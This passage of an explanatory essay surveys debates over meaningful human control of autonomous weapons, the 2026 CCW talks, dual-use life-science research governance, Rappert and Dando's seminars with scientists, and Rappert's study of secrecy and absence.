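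Under this proposal, people would have to keep real control over individual attacks. The organisation began with two situations that it expected most people to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, an operator presses a button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding what is happening. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out the second situation. There is also a legal argument for such control, because a commander must judge whether an attack is proportionate and can hardly do so without a reasonable idea of what the weapon will strike, where and when.

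The idea has spread well beyond one campaign group. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) refers to more than a decade of work on the consequences of removing such control. In November 2026 the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that they must act now to preserve that control.

A common complaint is that "meaningful human control" has no clear requirements. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* lists "human control" among several key terms that remain vague. A general might claim to have meaningful control after approving a list of target types for the coming week, while a campaigner might insist that a person approve every shot.

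Supporters can reply that "excessive" civilian harm is no more precise, yet armies still apply the rule of proportionality. This defence is weaker than it looks, because Rappert and colleagues criticised existing law partly for open terms that let a reasonable reviewer approve a weapon despite concerns about its humanitarian impact. A treaty that merely repeated the phrase would have the same fault. To restrain anyone much, it would probably have to limit how long a weapon may search, over what area and for which targets.

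### Whether existing law is enough

Several governments doubt that they need a new rule. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) reports that Australia considered a sweeping ban premature. Australia submitted two papers to the CCW's expert group to show that existing international humanitarian law could regulate both current and envisaged weapons. One explained how Australia reviews its weapons. On this view, weapons that pass review need no special ban, because any that cannot comply with the law should fail.

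In a briefing paper for CCW delegates, the organisation Article 36 (2016) described doubts about relying on weapon reviews, since only a small minority of states were known to conduct them and different states could reach inconsistent results. It also argued that autonomous weapons raise ethical and political questions about giving up human control, which governments should settle together rather than leave to weapon reviewers. This second objection would apply even if every state had an excellent review process.

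Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) treats reviews as essential but insufficient. It also notes that the United States and Israel conduct them as national policy, without conceding that any treaty or customary law requires them to. On that view, both countries could stop the reviews without breaching international law.

The technology may also change what a review has to cover. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* argues that states may need to adapt their usual approach to the characteristics of AI. For instance, if an army updates a weapon's software after approval, soldiers may be using a version that no lawyer has examined. Since 2023, Australia has hosted or helped to convene three expert meetings where governments could compare their review practices. These meetings are close to what Rappert and his co-authors wanted,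 although taking part is voluntary.

### The CCW talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. Rappert and colleagues had already warned that its consensus rule was likely to "severely limit" any new prohibitions. The treaty's review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, largely confirmed their warning.

Support for negotiations was broad beforehand. On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. The group, which included Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end. The ICRC counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations. Russia, the United States and Israel were among the opponents of a timetable, and the United States largely favoured letting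 each state impose its own controls in line with existing law.

At first, a clear majority at the conference backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the text changed. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft no longer included a commitment to a binding treaty, but states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus and left its legal status undecided.

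Løvold belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, and he relied partly on what delegates told one another in the corridors. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News confirms the main result, which is that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Løvold's title blames both Russia and the United States, but his account of the final hours contains much more about Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal that year.

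Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as opponents of cluster munitions did in 2007. Russia could not veto a treaty made that way, but Russia and the United States probably would not join it. Moyes and Nash accepted that drawback in 2012, arguing that a strong standard would influence even the states that broke it. They also warned that such talks are expensive and hard to start while diplomats are busy with standing meetings. The CCW has now agreed to two more years of those meetings.

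## Life-science research that could be misused, and the study of secrecy

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Talks on a protocol to verify compliance collapsed in the summer of 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans that autumn, and in November President Bush called for measures including a code of conduct for bioscientists. The treaty's members then chose codes of conduct as their topic for 2005.

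Codes of conduct were meant to address dual-use research, which scientists do for beneficial ends but others could use to cause harm. In the standard example, published in 2001, scientists in Australia trying to develop a contraceptive for wild rodents unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Readers worried that someone might do the same with smallpox. Other teams made poliovirus artificially in 2002 and reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005.

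*New Scientist* had already asked for a code in a 1968 editorial. Rappert and Dando quoted the editorial in *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct with Dual-Use Perspectives* as evidence that interest in the idea comes and goes. A voluntary code appealed after 2001 because governments that could not agree on inspections could still agree to encourage good behaviour.

### Fifty seminars

Rappert wanted to know what working scientists thought of this. He and Malcolm Dando, a biologist by training who taught international security at the University of Bradford, offered university life-science departments a seminar for their regular series. They approached 85 departments and ran 25 seminars between October 2004 and May 2005, 24 in Britain and one in Germany. By autumn 2006 they had added twelve in the United States, seven in South Africa, four in the Netherlands and two in Finland. British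 audiences averaged 25 people, so the 50 seminars probably reached more than 1,000.

In the sessions described in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005), Dando and Rappert showed scientists a slide about an experiment or a proposed rule, asked a question, and let them argue with one another before moving on. The questions included whether the mousepox result should have appeared in a virology journal, whether it should also have appeared in *New Scientist*, whether the researchers should have gone ahead if they had foreseen the danger, and whether national committees to oversee risky experiments would help. They usually covered eight to ten slides in an hour. Dando and Rappert recorded the discussions with permission and analysed the transcripts separately.

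Few participants had thought about the subject before. It was rare for more than a tenth of an audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment, and almost nobody mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention. Most who spoke about terrorism doubted that advanced biology added much to the threat, because terrorists had cheaper and simpler methods.

The most common argument against stopping an experiment was that someone else would do it anyway. One participant said stopping one was "almost like trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". Many also thought the results would get out even if no journal published them. Participants were frank about their own incentives, and agreed when the moderators repeated a remark from an earlier seminar that scientists must now "publicise or perish".

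Some participants saw merit in national oversight, but objections were far more frequent. Dando and Rappert heard each of four complaints more than ten times across fifteen seminars: that nobody could judge the dangers objectively, that good research would suffer, that people would evade the rules, and that Britain already overregulated the life sciences.

Discussions abroad were more alike than the organisers had expected. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, a paper by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando for the treaty's 2006 review conference, reports that American scientists knew more about the policy debate but responded in broadly the same way. Dutch audiences seemed slightly more willing to reconsider open publication. The seven South African seminars drew 249 people. Two audiences overwhelmingly welcomed proposals for oversight and three overwhelmingly rejected them. In five of the seminars,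 participants also questioned the organisers' motives, and some regarded bioterrorism as an American preoccupation.

### How the questions changed

Rappert made the seminars the subject of *Biotechnology, Security and the Search for Limits* (2007), a book as much about research methods as about biology. He and Dando had begun by looking for the point at which scientists would object to an experiment. In *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual-Use Research*, Rappert and Dando describe an early set of slides that quoted the geneticist Craig Venter calling the synthesis of a human pathogen "irresponsible". The slides then showed that the following year Venter's own team had built a virus that infects bacteria, and went on to the 1918 influenza virus as an extreme case.

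People who thought all science was inevitable were no more troubled by the extreme case than by the mild one, so the organisers dropped those slides. They added one on the rapid growth of American biodefence spending, hoping someone would point out that governments choose which science to fund, but nobody did. They then challenged the audience directly by comparing that spending with the small sums available for tropical diseases, and the conversation stopped.

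It worked better to wait until a participant mentioned funding and then ask how that fitted with the claim that research was inevitable. The question about *New Scientist* was also useful, because scientists who agreed that "we need to know" disagreed sharply about whether "we" included the public.

Near the end of the British series, a professor who had hosted one session asked for another, mainly for first-year biology students. Most of those who spoke favoured limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. The organisers had spent months refining their questions for sceptical senior scientists and found they had little to ask people who already agreed with them.

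Both men wanted a stronger ban on biological weapons and thought scientists should help to bring it about. They kept their opinions out of the discussions as far as they could, but they chose the examples and supplied most of the facts. Many participants never spoke. In 24 British seminars, only 19 people brought in outside knowledge of weapons or policy, and three of them got it wrong.

These problems do not much weaken the finding that scientists knew little about the debate. The organisers began to ask directly who had heard of the mousepox experiment, and a leading question is very unlikely to make people forget something they know. Departments that accepted the seminar were probably more interested than those that did not, so awareness elsewhere may have been lower still.

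The finding that scientists opposed oversight is weaker, because the tallies count remarks rather than people and the organisers kept changing the questions. The first-year students show how much the results depended on who attended. Dando and Rappert believed the seminars were effective at raising awareness, but they based this on their own experience and participants' comments, which can't show whether anyone later worked differently.

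### From codes to education

The seminars gave Rappert a practical reason to doubt that codes would achieve much on their own. Rappert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that someone who believes every experiment will happen anyway would see little point in a code. By the time Rappert published an assessment of codes in 2007, the treaty's members had agreed that voluntary codes were useful but should not impede scientific discovery. An unofficial annex to their report suggested that codes address the intent and potential of research rather than define forbidden experiments, an approach that would give little help to a virologist with an alarming result.

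A code might have more force if it were tied to something scientists need, such as a licence. In 2005 Germany suggested that people working in genetic engineering or with dangerous microbes should need a licence, which would depend on training in the treaty and in ethics. The broader debate moved slowly, and Shang and Dando (2020) were still urging the treaty's members to agree on a code, this time one proposed by China.

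Rappert argues for education because most proposals leave scientists to govern themselves, which they cannot do if they don't know what to look for. He and his colleagues also asked who was qualified to teach the subject, and whether teachers should tell scientists what to think or help them decide. Their own seminars helped scientists decide, but reached only a few dozen people at a time. To reach more, they filmed a session at the New York Academy of Sciences in March 2006 and wrote a role-play exercise for university courses. However, education does nothing about the pressure to publish, which participants had described very clearly.

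*A Web of Prevention* (2007), which Rappert edited with Caitríona McLeish, treats education as one measure among many. The title refers to overlapping protections against biological weapons, such as the treaty, national laws, secure laboratories, export controls, disease surveillance and reviews of research. If one fails, another may still work, but it is hard to tell which ones are working, and each institution may assume that another will catch the problem. One contributor, Elisa Harris, argued for independent review of research by people with scientific and security expertise, partly because researchers have a conflict of interest in judging their own work.

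### What "biosecurity" means

People who worked on these measures did not agree on what to call them. "Biosecurity" had long referred to keeping crops and livestock free of disease. Laboratory managers use it to mean keeping dangerous microbes from people who might misuse them, and use "biosafety" to mean protecting people from the microbes. French and Spanish have a single word for both.

*The Definitions, Uses, and Implications of Biosecurity* (Rappert 2009) describes a 2008 conference of experts in Budapest. In one session, someone proposed an international group to settle the definition of "biosecurity". The participants in that session preferred to abandon the word, but it still appeared frequently in the conference report.

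Rappert declined to define the word himself. He thought its vagueness was part of its usefulness, because it let people with different aims work together and seek money under one heading. Those aims could conflict. At a workshop in Uganda in 2008, Ben Steyn, an adviser to South Africa's surgeon general, argued that existing diseases were a far greater threat in Africa than deliberate attack and had a better claim on scarce funds. Others used the word to complain that Western companies and health agencies collected disease samples from poor countries and gave them little in return.

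Rappert and Chandré Gould brought together studies of seven countries in *Biosecurity* (2009). Gould, a South African researcher, had organised the seminars there. Outside the United States, the dominant view was that natural disease posed the greater threat. Rappert's approach explains well why people at these meetings talked past one another, but a laboratory inspector still needs a definition to work with.

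### Why reviewers found so little

In 2003, 32 journal editors agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. In *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, Rappert (2014) compiled scattered figures on the results of screening by journals and funders. The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as dual-use and rejected none for that reason. In early 2012 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted 785 projects on especially dangerous pathogens or toxins and classed ten as "of concern". As far as Rappert could tell, no formal civilian review since 2003 had ultimately concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits.

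The nearest exception was a pair of papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended publishing them without certain details, but it reversed its advice in March 2012, citing new information. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the board had been looking for a way "to get us out of this difficult situation".

Rappert gave several reasons for the low numbers. Reviewers look at one experiment or paper at a time, and each usually adds so little to existing knowledge that reviewers can say the danger was already there. They seldom examine a whole line of research, such as the years of funded and published work that led to the reconstruction of the 1918 virus. Many systems also rely on scientists to flag their own projects, and the seminars had shown that few knew about the issue. Above all, critics had to substantiate the risks while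 everyone assumed the benefits, the same uneven burden of proof he had found with weapons.

He also pointed out that nobody had worked out how to do the weighing. A reviewer would have to estimate whether unknown people might use a result for an unspecified weapon at an unspecified time. Official guidelines set out who should meet and in what order, but not how to make that estimate.

No one systematically collected the results of reviews. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey by David Resnik and colleagues in which only 7.7 percent of 155 journals had a written dual-use policy. Resnik's team called for more policies, but Rappert objected that they had not asked whether existing policies made any difference.

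Reviewers may have flagged few papers because few were dangerous. Most biology is of little use to a weapon-maker, and published methods are hard to reproduce without practical skill, as Rappert stressed. Attacks have also been rare. His figures cannot rule this explanation out, but reviewers would also have flagged few papers if they were bad at recognising danger. He did cite a 2007 American survey in which nearly one in six scientists said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. But only 16 percent of those approached completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond.

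A better test would be to have independent specialists re-examine a random sample of papers that had passed. Until someone does, the absence of cases is weak evidence either way. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* reasonably warns against treating the lack of documented cases in Latin America as a lack of vulnerability, though it does not show vulnerability either.

Rappert's alternative was precaution, which allows people to deliberate or act before they have proof of harm. In some versions, governments make rules for whole classes of research instead of judging each project. Rappert was more interested in precaution as a way of deliberating, in which reviewers state their assumptions, admit what they don't know and involve a wider range of people, including the public. This would probably improve discussions, but a funder would still have to decide whether to approve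 the grant.

### American policy in 2026

The United States has since moved sharply towards rules for whole classes of research. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy that ends federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could give a pathogen harmful new properties. The policy also tightens oversight of foreign collaboration, according to the CIDRAP headline *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

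*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, gives the fullest account of the US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The policy bars funding for seven kinds of work, including research that could make a pathogen more transmissible and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 virus. It appears to cover all pathogens rather than a fixed list. Researchers must assess risks and benefits before they apply, and an independent board, not the funding agencies, will review possible cases. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

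This partly addresses Rappert's complaint about the burden of proof, since researchers must assess the risks as well as the benefits before they receive money. But the policy still relies on researchers and universities to spot risky work, and its broad categories can include work that poses little danger. The government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remain on hold under the new policy.

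Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Much depends on the detailed guidance, which agencies had 120 days to produce. The policy does not cover privately funded research, which the government hopes to regulate through new legislation.

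### Studying what is not said

The missing cases of dangerous research are an example of what Rappert calls absence, meaning things that go unsaid, uncounted or unasked. On his University of Exeter page, he traces this interest to working among police, security officials and diplomats, in settings where people often decide what to disclose. His interest includes deliberate secrecy, grievances that people never form and policies that nobody pursues. *Absence in Science, Security and Policy* (2016), which he edited with Brian Balmer, a scholar of science policy, applies the idea to subjects from research agendas to global strategy.

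A researcher cannot observe an absence directly, but can compare a setting where something is missing with one where it appears. Rappert made two such comparisons in his 2014 article. He contrasted the near-silence of formal reviews with the survey in which scientists reported changing their own work. He also noted that related virus research before and after the 2001 mousepox paper had attracted little attention, although the Australian team thought that it too showed how to make viruses more lethal. Such comparisons show that silence was not the only possible outcome, but explaining it requires asking the people involved.

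Those people often talk only on condition that the researcher keeps their secrets, so a researcher who studies secrecy in this way also practises it. Dando and Rappert promised not to identify any person or institution in their seminars. In the 2014 article Rappert also reported that interviewees at "one national biodefense establishment" preferred professional judgement to elaborate calculations of risk. He did not name the country, so readers cannot check the claim or judge how much weight it deserves.

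Rappert responded by making the problem visible in how he wrote. In *Experimental Secrets*, Rappert (2009) recounts five years of international efforts to devise codes for scientists, mixing styles, formats and points of view to convey what the diplomacy was like. The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book includes praise from the cluster munitions campaigner Thomas Nash and the sociologist Wenda Bauchspies, but both have written with Rappert, so neither is a very independent judge. Unconventional writing can remind readers that an account is partial, but they still can't see the evidence that the author has promised to withhold.

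South Africa's former chemical and biological weapons programme is a larger example of the problem. The apartheid government ran it in secret from the early 1980s under the name Project Coast. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on it in 1998, and in 2002 a court acquitted its former head, the cardiologist Wouter Basson, of all his remaining charges. Gould had studied the programme for years and co-wrote a book about it. She and Rappert returned to it in *The Dis-eases of Secrecy* (2018), which is about history, memory and justice. They developed the book through a project that was also meant to produce an interactive archive.

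A gap in such a history may exist because an official destroyed a document, a witness refused to speak, or nobody asked. Each cause calls for different evidence, and the word "absence" does not distinguish between them. Disclosure doesn't necessarily lead to discussion. Eight years after the commission's hearings, some South African scientists at the seminars still treated biological weapons as an American worry, although their own country had recently had a programme.

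The idea also has a more basic weakness: anything can be called absent. Every report omits countless things, and Rappert has looked for absences even in the neuroscience of meditation. A critic could pick whichever omission suits the argument. A claim of absence is much stronger when a law, a promise or an established practice gave people reason to expect the missing thing. Britain's failure to study the civilian harm from its cluster bombs meets that standard, because commanders had to consider foreseeable harm. Its refusal to estimate the number of Iraqi dead also does, because ministers publicly disputed other people's estimates. Unpublished weapons reviews are a harder case, because the law requires the review but not its publication. A biologist who doesn't mention the Biological Weapons Convention during an hour's seminar may not know about it, or may have wanted to discuss something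 else.
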